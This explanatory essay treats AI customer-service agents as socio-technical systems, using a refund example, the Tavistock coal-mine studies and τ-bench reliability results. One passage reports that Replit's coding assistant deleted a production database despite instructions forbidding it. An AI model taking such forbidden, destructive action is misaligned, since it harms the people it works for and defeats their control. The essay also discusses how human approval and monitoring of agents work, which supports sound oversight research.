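# AI agents, human operators and customers in live business processes: safety as a property of the whole system

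## What the system consists of, and why its safety is more than the model's

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database query, observes the result and plans again. Companies and public bodies now use agents to answer customers, look up orders and change accounts, while employees supervise the agents or take over their cases. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 about their use of agents. The agents that dealt with customers mostly had narrow jobs, such as extracting data from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook of procedures.

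The organisation that uses an agent in this way is the deploying organisation. Its agent, customers, employees, written rules, databases and monitoring software all contribute to every outcome, and researchers disagree about how much of the system's safety depends on the model.

### One refund, from the customer to the manager

Suppose a customer of an online shop paid £240 for a coffee machine that never arrived. The shop has already refused her a refund, and she opens the chat window to dispute the refusal.

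Her message goes to an agent, which Reid and colleagues divide into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model takes in and produces text, but cannot act on an account by itself. The harness turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back as new input, and can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold supplies tools and memory. Under this definition, a chatbot without this loop of action and feedback is not an agent, while a self-driving car is a much narrower kind of agent.

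In the coffee machine case, the loop might run three or four times. The model requests the order record, finds that the carrier lists the parcel as delivered, and requests the customer's earlier messages. It then compares all of this with the shop's business rules, which are the written conditions on what the shop may say, grant or change for a customer. One rule allows a refund for a parcel that never arrived, but another rules it out if the carrier has recorded a delivery.

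To pay the money back, the agent must send a request to the payment system. The agent's authority is the set of actions the shop's systems will carry out at its request. This depends on software permissions, so an agent with permission to issue any refund keeps that permission even if its instructions limit refunds. A constraint is a limit on what the agent can do or say. The shop can write one into the agent's instructions, program it into the payment system or ask a person to enforce it. A written instruction works only as long as the model follows it, whereas a limit in the payment system holds even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

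Monitoring software scans the trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's inputs, tool requests and results, and raises an alarm on patterns somebody chose beforehand, such as an angry customer or an unusually large refund. An alarm, a customer who asks for a person, or an operator who steps in can trigger an escalation, which passes the case to a human operator. Human operators are the employees or contractors who supervise agents, answer their requests or take over their cases. Their manager decides how many of them work each shift, how long a case may take and what share of cases the agent should close alone. These decisions determine whether an operator has time to read about the coffee machine, even though the manager will never hear of it.

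Other companies may also be involved in the process. Suppliers sell agents as a service and often send engineers to fit them to the buyer's systems. The customer may be using an agent too. Reid and colleagues report that consumers' own agents have started using companies' services.

A socio-technical system consists of the people, tools, rules and tasks that together produce a result. *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (Xu and Gao, 2024) traces the idea to research in British coal mines and identifies joint optimisation as its main prescription. This means designing the technical and social parts for each other instead of perfecting one and fitting the other to it.

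### Capability, reliability and system safety

Capability is what the model can do, such as read the order record, find the right rule and work out the sum. Reliability is how consistently it does so when the same dispute comes in again, perhaps worded differently. System safety is whether the process as a whole avoids harm.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how far the first two diverge. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and on 26 tasks from a customer-service simulation, running every task five times. One of their twelve metrics, outcome consistency, is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. A task that the agent solves in all five runs scores 1, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also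 score 1, so an agent that wrongly refuses the coffee-machine refund every time counts as perfectly consistent. Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, although it improved moderately on the customer-service tasks.

The same researchers also score safety, which they define as one minus the product of the probability of a rule violation and the average severity of violations. Low, medium and high severity have weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also report frequency and severity separately, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models. Safety here means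 only the bounded severity of an agent's own failures, and the simulation does not include an operator with a full queue or a carrier with a misleading database.

Those hurt the customer with the coffee machine. The carrier might list a parcel as delivered once a driver leaves it at a pick-up point, while the shop takes "delivered" to mean that the customer has it. The agent reads the record correctly, applies the right rule and politely refuses each time she asks. The monitoring software looks for large payouts because the shop worries about fraud, so a refusal raises no alarm, and no operator opens the case. Every part has met its specification, but the customer has lost £240. A more capable model might have considered whether the parcel was at a pick-up point, but its task didn't require that.

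Now suppose a flawed model adds a zero to a £240 refund and requests £2,400. The payment system rejects any refund above the original charge and returns an error, and the model requests £240 on the next pass through the loop. Nobody loses money, but the shop may not learn of the mistake. This is dangerous because if another team later removes the limit to speed up bulk refunds, the same mistake will cost £2,160.

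Safety researchers consider it ordinary for a system to cause harm when none of its parts is broken. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of research into disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It describes safety as emergent, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and cannot be described simply in terms of any one part. The paper cites Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. The version in the new aircraft differed in ways that Boeing did not communicate to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. The subsystem's good record in the tanker was poor evidence of how it would perform in the 737, and the same caution applies to a model that handled refunds well at another company.

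### Advice, approval and supervision

How much an agent's error matters depends on where in the process a person can catch it before it affects the customer. In the most cautious arrangement, the agent only advises. It reads the dispute and drafts a recommendation, and an employee makes the decision and issues any refund from her own screen, so the agent needs no authority over payments.

When actions require approval, the agent prepares the refund and the harness holds it until an operator releases it. The operator sees each action before it takes effect, so she can catch the agent's mistakes if she reads what she approves.

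A supervised agent acts immediately while an operator, who is usually watching many conversations at a time, can interrupt or take over. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone, even though the model is the same in both cases.

As people gain experience with an agent, they tend to stop approving each action and supervise it instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks its user to approve each action. New users switched approval off in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as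 a shift from checking every step to watching and intervening when needed. That may well be right for programmers, who supervise one piece of work that they understand and can test. An operator who oversees dozens of strangers' disputes is in a weaker position, so the finding should not reassure a shop much.

### What real time adds

An operator who needs two minutes to read a case can clear thirty an hour. If an agent handles six hundred disputes an hour, the business must either pay twenty operators to approve its decisions or keep customers waiting in a queue. Reid and colleagues, who write mainly about agents that deal with other agents, warn that human overseers can't keep up when agents act at machine speed. They add that many copies of one agent share its flaws. If the agent misunderstands the word "delivered", it gets every case wrong in the same afternoon, whereas a clerk who makes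 that mistake gets only her own cases wrong.

Some of these actions cannot be undone. The shop can correct its own database, but to recover money or information that has left the organisation, it needs the other side's cooperation or a court. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents were irreversible, and that 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude models made these classifications from individual tool calls. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, and at most a few per cent came from customer service. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so the share must be far higher for an agent whose whole job is to write to customers.

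### Is safety a property of the model?

The systems view came to generative AI from safety engineering. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed evaluating such systems at three layers. The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical components in isolation, such as whether the agent calculates the right refund. The human interaction layer covers people using the system, such as whether customers believe a wrong refusal or operators approve drafts without reading them. The systemic impact layer covers institutions, the economy and the environment, including local settings such as a single clinic. For the shop, it would include what happens to complaints and jobs once the agent has been there a year. The researchers collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023 and found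 most of them at the capability layer, which they judged "critical, but insufficient".

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that when a model is asked to write a phishing email, the request looks like one for an ordinary email with a link. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model never receives, so the model could reliably refuse only by refusing to write emails at all. Refund fraud poses the same problem. An honest customer and a thief can send identical messages, and the evidence that distinguishes them is in payment histories and other accounts, so the defence also has to operate where that evidence is available.

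The essay supports the coffee-machine case less well, because Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument holds less strongly for accidents. They make an exception for some content that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and they do not call model alignment useless. For accidents, the case rests on safety engineering. Dobbe (2025) makes it in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts surveyed the field. He objects that people mistake model reliability for safety, which engineers can design only into the whole system of model, software, operators, users and organisation. Kroll and colleagues agree, and treat benchmark results, including those for "safety" and "alignment", as facts about a component. They also reject questions about risk "from AI" as such.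 That is a much larger claim, and a refund desk provides no evidence for it.

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either do not help. One strong reason to keep the model in view is that a shop can only program the limits it has thought of. Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. A defender of the systems view will rightly answer that nobody should have given the assistant the authority to delete the database, but until someone thought to withhold that authority, only the model's own conduct could have prevented the deletion.

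In the simulation of airline customer service, the newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested broke the rules markedly less often than older ones.

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than its users interrupted it. The company considers a model stopping when unsure to be a safety property that complements permissions and human oversight, but acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments. An agent that did this might have asked the customer whether she had looked at the pick-up point.

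The two camps are closer than their titles suggest, since Kroll and colleagues call good model properties necessary and Anthropic calls outside safeguards necessary too. Cases differ in how much of the agent's conduct the organisation can constrain beforehand. Hazard analysis, which finds the dangerous states of a process before they cause harm, can lengthen the list of constraints. For payments, the list can be short and strict. One line of code, for example, caps a refund at the original charge. No comparable line covers everything an agent might tell a customer about her rights, so there the shop depends far more on the model.

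## British coal mines: where socio-technical theory came from

In 1949, productivity in the newly nationalised British coal industry was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Miners were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about one shift in five. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981), Eric Trist recalls how he came to study these problems at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London with Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there as a researcher. Their 1951 paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, is the founding text of socio-technical theory.

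### From the small team to the three-shift cycle

Before mechanisation, a team of about three to six men cut coal at one spot, shovelled it into carts and moved the carts to the main haulage. According to The Lean Thinker's *What is a “Socio-Technical System”?* (2022), a practitioner's simplified retelling of the 1951 paper, these teams largely supervised themselves because distance and working conditions kept managers away. A team that met hard coal took longer but didn't delay the others. However, the men were more loyal to their team than to the mine, and they hoarded carts when there weren't enough.

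The longwall method replaced these scattered workplaces with a single coal face up to about 200 metres long, and spread the work over three shifts. The evening shift drilled holes for explosives, cut a slot under the seam and took down the conveyor. The night shift rebuilt the conveyor further forward and extended the tunnels at either end. Explosives then brought the coal down. On the day shift, men called fillers shovelled the loose coal onto the conveyor. Only the fillers sent coal out of the mine, and they were paid by the ton.

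If a shot left coal stuck to the roof, or the night shift assembled the conveyor badly, the men responsible had gone home by the time the fillers had to deal with it. The fillers lost time and wages, and when they failed to clear the face, the next cycle started late. Each filler depended on men he no longer saw and had become, in Trist and Bamforth's words, "one of a large aggregate serviced by the same small group of preparation workers". The shifts came to resent one another and the management, and the fillers stopped making any extra effort.

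The Lean Thinker adds that productivity plummeted and that the study was meant to find out why. Trist, who was there, remembers instead that output rose, but more slowly than mechanisation. He traces the research to Bamforth's return to his old pit in South Yorkshire, where miners on a new seam, the Haighmoor, worked in groups that swapped jobs and shifts among themselves with very little supervision. Accidents and absence were low and output was high. The regional coal board, which feared that such groups would weaken its control, stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in print. The founding paper is therefore mainly about the arrangement that worked badly, and measured evidence for these groups came later, from another coalfield.

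### Two coal faces with the same equipment

That evidence came from a study in Durham, which Trist and three co-workers published as a book in 1963. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, is a revised version of two of the book's chapters. It compares two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Both used the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs.

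On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own main task and pay. The cutters were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton and cared little how their roof supports would hinder the pullers, who moved the conveyor forward on the next shift. The pullers left old supports lying in the path of the cutting machine. On the other face, which the miners called composite, 41 men formed one team and divided one payment equally. They rotated between tasks and shifts by a system of their own, and whoever finished early started on the next task.

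| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent outside the planned tasks | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts lost to absence of all kinds | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

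Breakdowns and other unavoidable causes accounted for only 7 of the 32 percentage points of lost time on the conventional face. The other 25 were spent on work that one group had created for another. Nobody objected to doing this work because the mine paid extra for it, and the managers considered the face quite normal.

The composite face produced about 50% more tons per man, but it had a 26-inch seam, against 21 inches at the other face, and a better haulage system. When output is measured against what each face could have produced, the lead was a little over 20%. Trist's 1981 history puts the gain at 25% and describes the comparison face as similar in every respect except work organisation, a closer match than the detailed account supports. The absence figures also slightly overstate the composite team's advantage, since absence across its whole pit averaged only 12%.

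A larger difficulty is that the men on the composite face had chosen their own team-mates and worked under a different pay agreement, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of self-management from the effects of selection and pay. Trist and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one face of each kind, and they claim to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. They expected the best conventional faces to outperform the weakest composite ones.

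A comparison with a neighbouring team in the same pit removes some of these doubts. That team was also self-selected and had the same equipment and pay agreement as the composite team, but its members mostly kept to one job and one place. The composite team, whose members rotated between jobs, extracted only 2 to 3% more of the available coal. When the seam deteriorated and the load grew, one-day absences doubled in the fixed-job team but did not change significantly in the rotating team, whose members could relieve each other. With pay and selection held equal, the form of organisation had a small effect on output and a marked effect on how people coped with harder conditions. Staffing plans for a support desk tend to account for output but overlook the strain on staff.

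### Four principles and a support desk

Albert Cherns summarised the lessons of such studies in a list of design principles in 1976, which he revised in 1987. Chris Clegg extended the approach to information technology in 2000. Four of the principles matter most for an organisation that deploys an AI agent alongside its staff.

Joint optimisation follows from the fact that the same machines allowed two very different ways of organising work. The cutters and fillers at the conventional face were competent, but the pay system set them against each other. A shop can create the same conflict if it judges the engineers who maintain its AI agent by the share of cases closed without a person, and its human operators by the minutes they spend per case. The engineers can improve their figure by making it harder to reach an operator, and the operators can improve theirs by sending half-read disputes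 back to the agent. Both figures look good while customers are passed back and forth without a resolution. A shared measure, such as the number of disputes that stay resolved for a month, would partly serve the same purpose as the miners' shared pay.

Trist and Bamforth used the term responsible autonomy for a group that answers for a whole task and decides for itself how to divide it. The composite miners had both responsibility and autonomy, because they had a stake in the result and controlled their rota. At the support desk, the operators who handle delivery disputes might decide among themselves who checks the agent's drafts and who takes over from it, and swap when one of them needs a break from angry customers. If their manager lets them choose their shifts but gives them no say over which cases the agent passes on, they have less autonomy than the miners had.

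A variance is a departure from how the process is expected to run, and Cherns's rule was to control it as close as possible to where it arises. On the conventional face, the groups could not correct a late cycle because the next task belonged to somebody else. The first manager responsible for the whole cycle was three ranks above the coal face and worried mainly about costs. When a cycle ran late, the composite team caught up. For the shop in the coffee-machine case, Cherns's rule means that an operator who discovers that the carrier writes "delivered" for parcels left at a pick-up point can immediately suspend the agent's refusals for that carrier. If she can only grant the refund she is handling, the agent will make the same mistake with the next customer.

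Correcting a variance near its source doesn't always mean correcting all of it at once. In Durham, the fixed-job team insisted on making up every delay within the shift that inherited it, while the rotating team let two or three shifts absorb it. The stricter habit produced more strain. In a process that uses an AI agent, a backlog of disputes can wait for the next shift, but a wrong rule in the agent's instructions can't, because the agent will have applied it hundreds of times by then.

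Minimal specification means fixing what is essential and leaving the rest to the people who do the work. The rotating team required a qualified man in every workplace but did not specify which man. Its pay agreement had seven items. Pay on the conventional face depended on 170, and supervisors there spent much of their day bargaining over them. Without that bargaining, supervisors on the composite face gave more time to safety. A shop might likewise cap refunds and require a person with access to the carrier's records to review any refusal a customer disputes. The operator could decide whether to phone the customer, write to her or ask the carrier first.

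### Criticisms of the theory

Critics have long complained that the prescriptions are vague. "Joint optimisation" has no unit of measurement, and a defender can always explain a failure by saying that the parts did not fit. The Durham researchers had a partial answer, since they specified that their hypothesis would be supported if the composite face did better than both the conventional face and a composite face with some conventional features. The principles also rule out some designs, such as paying cutters by the yard regardless of the mess they leave. But a manager cannot use them to calculate how many operators a shift needs.

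The evidence is also thin and may be biased. Mumford (2006) describes how the Tavistock researchers wanted their projects to combine research with therapy, which meant improving unsatisfactory workplaces as well as studying them, so they may have been inclined to find the results they hoped for. However, they took much of the production data for the two composite teams from pit records, and the National Coal Board did not dispute the results. Trist also cites similar successes elsewhere, including an Indian textile mill where workers took charge of groups of looms. But these were all workplaces that had agreed to admit the researchers, and several of the experiments did not last. In the mill's older, non-automatic weaving sheds, work gradually returned to conventional methods after training lapsed and new middle managers arrived.

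The most damaging criticism is that the theory neglects power, and Trist's own history supports it. Boards and owners turned down arrangements that had raised output. The leader of the textile workers' union told Trist that other Indian mills had not copied the experiment because their owners did not want to share power. TheoryHub's *Socio-Technical Theory* calls early support for the theory underwhelming and says this shifted in the 1980s. Trist partly attributes the setbacks to "envious attacks" on innovators, an idea from psychoanalysis. His own evidence suggests more simply that managers stood to lose control and sometimes their jobs. In Durham, the composite faces needed only two of the three officials who ran the shifts.

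The miners' interests were not the same as the mine's either. Their bonus depended on the volume of coal, so as the seam thinned and the share of stone grew, they shifted more material for less reward. By the last months each filler was handling 17.5 tons a shift. An employer can use a well-organised team to get more work out of people, and the theory has no rule for dividing the gains. In 1987 Cherns added a principle on power and authority, which says that people who need resources for their work should have authority over them. That would help an operator who needs access to the carrier's records, but she and her employer would still have to bargain over whether the hours the agent saves should go into shorter queues, higher pay or redundancies.

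### A machine that converses, and a customer inside the system

A coal-cutting machine had no discretion, so Trist could clearly separate the human system from the nonhuman one. An agent is nonhuman but fills a role that used to belong to a clerk. Dobbe (2025) and Kroll and colleagues (2026) treat the model as one component of a larger system, and the coal studies provide a good reason to agree. Rotation and shared pay worked on the composite face because a man who left a mess might have to clear it up himself or lose money by it. An agent has no wages to lose and does no further work on a case after passing it to an operator, so the shop has to build the missing feedback deliberately, for example by having someone compare the agent's decision with what the operator later found and correct the instructions.

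Copies of an agent are also a poor substitute for a composite team, although each copy can do every task. Trist credits composite teams with a wide range of responses because each member has several skills. Reid and colleagues (2026) warn that copies share their flaws, so a hundred copies may have no wider a range than one. Only a person or a different check can catch a mistake they all make.

But unlike a conveyor, an agent interprets rules and chooses its words, which makes minimal specification riskier. Miners could fill the gaps in a short agreement because they had years of experience and a common interest in finishing the cycle. A shop that leaves gaps in an agent's instructions relies on whatever the model does with them, and Rabanser and colleagues (2026) found that this can vary between runs of the same task. The shop should therefore leave gaps only where it has tested what the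 agent does.

Trist describes a closer precedent for the operators' work. Tavistock researchers who studied chemical plants and power stations around 1960 found that the worker now stood outside the technology, monitoring and adjusting it, and needed perception and judgement more than manual skill. An operator watching a dozen chats does a similar job, but instead of a number on a pressure gauge, she reads an agent's fluent explanation of why it refused a refund. She may accept that explanation without opening the order record.

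Customers are a bigger departure from the mines, where people worked on coal, which has no interests and cannot be harmed. Trist did recognise that hospitals, which treat people as well as employ them, have human and technical aims that can conflict, and the Tavistock Institute's *Socio-Technical Systems* now lists supermarket self-checkouts among its examples. A customer at a checkout or in a chat window does part of the work and also suffers when it goes wrong.

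An arrangement can suit everyone who works in it at an outsider's expense. On the conventional coal face, the groups tolerated the work they made for each other because the mine's budget paid for it. At the support desk, the loss can fall on the customer. The agent closes her case and the operators keep a short queue, but she is still missing £240. Designing the agent and the staff's work for each other will not prevent this unless the shop also measures what happened to her, for instance by phoning a sample of refused customers a week later.

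She is also closest to the source of the variance, because she knows that no parcel came. The shop can't let her correct it herself, since a thief would tell the same story, but it can give her a way to reach an operator who has the time and ability to check the carrier's records.

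## The τ-bench tests: does an agent keep to business rules with a customer?

τ-bench is a widely used test of how agents follow their instructions. The tau stands for "tool-agent-user". Yao, Shinn and colleagues built it at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, and describe it in *τ-bench* (2025). The test has an agent, a set of business rules and a customer but no human operators, so it measures how well a model keeps to the rules when nobody steps in.

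### How a test conversation works

The test has two versions. The airline version has 50 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The retail version has 115 tasks and 1,000 orders. The agent receives a rule document as its instructions. It can read or change the database only through tools, such as one for looking up a reservation and one for cancelling it.

A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. The instruction describes who the customer is, what she wants and what she will accept, so the agent has to find this out by talking to her. Some customers are difficult to deal with. For example, one instruction includes the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

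When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any figures the customer needed, such as a price. The agent passes only if both are right. Nobody has to judge the conversation itself, which can take any course, because the researchers wrote each task so that the rules and the customer's wishes allow only one final database.

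The tools enforce only some of the rules. They reject a payment card that isn't in the customer's profile, but they will change a ticket that the rules forbid changing. A real airline could program more of its rules into the software, but τ-bench leaves many of them for the model to follow.

### A forbidden change of flight

In one airline task, a customer called Mia Li has a ticket to Los Angeles and wants to fly to San Francisco on the same day instead. Under her hidden instruction, she wants to cancel the ticket and book a new one if the airline can't change it. At 3 p.m., the agent opens her reservation and finds a basic economy ticket that she bought at 6 p.m. the day before.

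The rules forbid changing the flights on a basic economy ticket. They also forbid changing the destination in any cabin, so a more expensive ticket would not have helped her. But customers may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, and she booked only 21 hours ago. The agent should therefore refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook. In the published example, the agent does this and cancels the reservation when she tells it to.

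If the agent had requested the forbidden change, the tool would have made it and the final database would have been wrong. The database would also have been wrong if the agent had only refused, because the old reservation would have remained. If Mia had written after 6 p.m., cancelling would normally have broken the rules too. The agent has to combine clauses from different parts of the document with two timestamps while the customer asks for something else.

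Yao and colleagues removed the rule document to test whether agents use it. The success rate of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. The retail rules are close to common sense, so the model could mostly comply without reading them. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow unusual rules, which are the ones a company most needs to test.

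The researchers also read 36 failed retail conversations in which the agent was at fault. In a quarter of them, the agent made a wrong decision under the rules. For example, the rules allow only one exchange per order, but the agent exchanged a single item, so the customer could not exchange the other. In more than half, it got a detail wrong, such as which lamp the customer wanted or what she would pay. In the rest, it handled only part of the request.

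### Average success and pass^k

A support agent receives the same kinds of request over and over, so a company needs to know whether it will handle them correctly every time. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, which is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. They run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over all tasks.

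C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, and pass^2 for that task is 0.54.

Programmers often use a more generous measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In the same example, pass@2 is 0.96. This measure suits code because automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works, but it suits customer service less well because a customer with a disputed refund gets only one attempt.

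Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time on average can have different pass^8 scores. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. If it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is 90%. Any other agent with a 90% average falls between these two figures, and its score is higher the more its failures are concentrated on particular tasks.

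Suppose each agent handles 1,000 disputes a day and gets 100 wrong. If the predictable agent fails whenever a customer paid with two gift cards, the shop can send those 100 disputes to human operators and leave the other 900 to the agent. The erratic agent's failures have nothing in common, so the shop can't predict them, and an operator would have to check all 1,000 disputes to find the 100 that went wrong.

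The shop can route even a predictable failure to a person only if it recognises the case early enough. The customer whose coffee machine never arrived sends the same opening message as anyone else with a missing parcel, with no mention of a pick-up point. The shop also needs the success rate for each kind of task, since pass^8 alone doesn't show which kinds fail.

Yao and colleagues published the first results in June 2024. GPT-4o did best, averaging 61.2% on retail tasks and 35.2% on airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail tasks was below 25%. If its failures had been spread evenly over the tasks, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the agent must have been fairly dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

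### When the customer also has to act

In both versions of τ-bench, the customer only talks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom version in which the simulated customer also has 30 tools for operating a mock phone. To repair a phone connection, the agent has to get the customer to use them. The agent can switch on roaming in the company's system, for instance, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode.

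The researchers built the tasks from small faults, each with a function that creates it, a function that repairs it and a check that it is gone. They combined these faults to generate 2,285 tasks and used 114 of them. The agent passes if the phone works at the end.

The researchers then gave the agent all the tools, including the customer's, along with a written summary of the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did 18 percentage points worse when it had to guide a customer than when it worked alone, and OpenAI's o4-mini did 25 points worse. Both models could solve many problems alone that they failed to solve with a customer. Agents also tended to do better with a simulated office administrator who was comfortable using a phone than with a simulated retired librarian who found technology overwhelming.

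This is good evidence that an agent's success depends on the people it works with as well as its own ability. But the simulated customer mainly had to follow instructions, and Barres and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't model the gap in understanding between an expert and a novice.

### Scores in 2026

Scores have risen a great deal since these tests came out. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the retail tasks in AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail*, a list of published results. It also ranked first on the telecom tasks in LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*. Researchers at Princeton University run two lists for the airline tasks. *TAU-bench Airline* covers all 50 tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the 26 left after they removed faulty ones.

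| Test | Best result at publication | Latest top score found |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, 115 tasks | 61.2%, GPT-4o (June 2024) | 91.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 (August 2026) |
| Airline, all 50 tasks | 35.2%, GPT-4o (June 2024) | 56%, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 models) |
| Airline, 26 checked tasks | – | 83.1%, model not named (March 2026) |
| Telecom, 114 tasks | 49%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (June 2025) | 99.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 (May 2026) |

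These figures vary in reliability. All 30 telecom results are self-reported, and LLM Stats lists none as verified. AnotherWrapper attributes the retail score to the original τ-bench, but it may come from the revised retail tasks in τ²-bench. Princeton has stopped adding new models to its list of results for all 50 airline tasks, so the 56% figure is out of date.

The test also has a third version. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *tau3 bench* listed four self-reported results for it, the highest being 72.9% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

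Better models keep to business rules more often, which supports the view that safety depends partly on the model. But even an average success rate of 91.9% is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 51% to 92%. At the lower end, a shop could not rely on the agent for any kind of request.

The Princeton results for the 26 checked tasks also include the measure of outcome consistency that Rabanser and colleagues (2026) use. The most accurate agent scored 0.77 on it. Another agent was only about five percentage points less accurate but scored 0.50, so its failures were much less predictable.

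The same list shows rule compliance separately from success. The most accurate agent failed in 17% of its runs but broke a rule in about 2%, so most of its failures involved no recorded violation. The least compliant agent broke a rule in about a third of its runs. A company that looks only at the success rate can't tell whether a failed run was harmless or broke a rule, for example by giving a forbidden refund.

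### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Princeton's cleaned list leaves out 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some had wrong passenger details in the answer key, and others were ambiguous or required actions on dates that had already passed. The worst had answer keys that contradicted the rules, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the rules prohibited it. An agent could pass these tasks only by breaking the rules.

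These faults make the older airline scores hard to interpret. An agent that solved all 26 sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would have scored 52%, close to the best result on the full set. The faulty tasks may therefore be the main reason agents scored no higher. The checked tasks are a better guide, but because there are only 26, each is worth almost four percentage points.

Another problem came to light in December 2025. Princeton had published results for an agent set-up called Few Shot, which gave the model worked examples to imitate, but the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. On 8 December, Princeton withdrew all Few Shot results and kept only those from a set-up without the leaked examples.

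Models may also have been trained on the tasks, since Sierra published them in 2024. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o for its experiments partly because the model came out a month before τ-bench. Nobody can say how much of the later improvement, if any, comes from training on the answers. A company can avoid the problem by writing private tests from its own rules and past disputes.

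### Simulated and real customers

Yao and colleagues checked their simulated customers by reading failed airline conversations, and attributed at most 4% of the failures to the customer. Barres and colleagues looked at all conversations, including successful ones, and found that the simulated customer made a mistake in 47% of airline conversations and 40% of retail ones. The mistake made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones. On the telecom tasks, where the customer's tools limited what it could do, only 16% of conversations contained a mistake.

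A simulated customer can follow its instructions perfectly and still not behave like a person. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) points out that researchers had seldom compared simulated customers with real people directly. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer, across all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

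The simulated customers were too helpful. People wrote short messages, so the agent had to ask for details, while the models tended to supply them all at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages. People were also more likely to accuse the agent of being ridiculous. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, and when the researchers prompted one model to behave more like a person, it became less realistic overall.

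Seshadri and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A company that tests its agent only with simulated customers would not discover that the agent serves some groups worse. Newer agents may have a smaller gap, but this would need to be tested.

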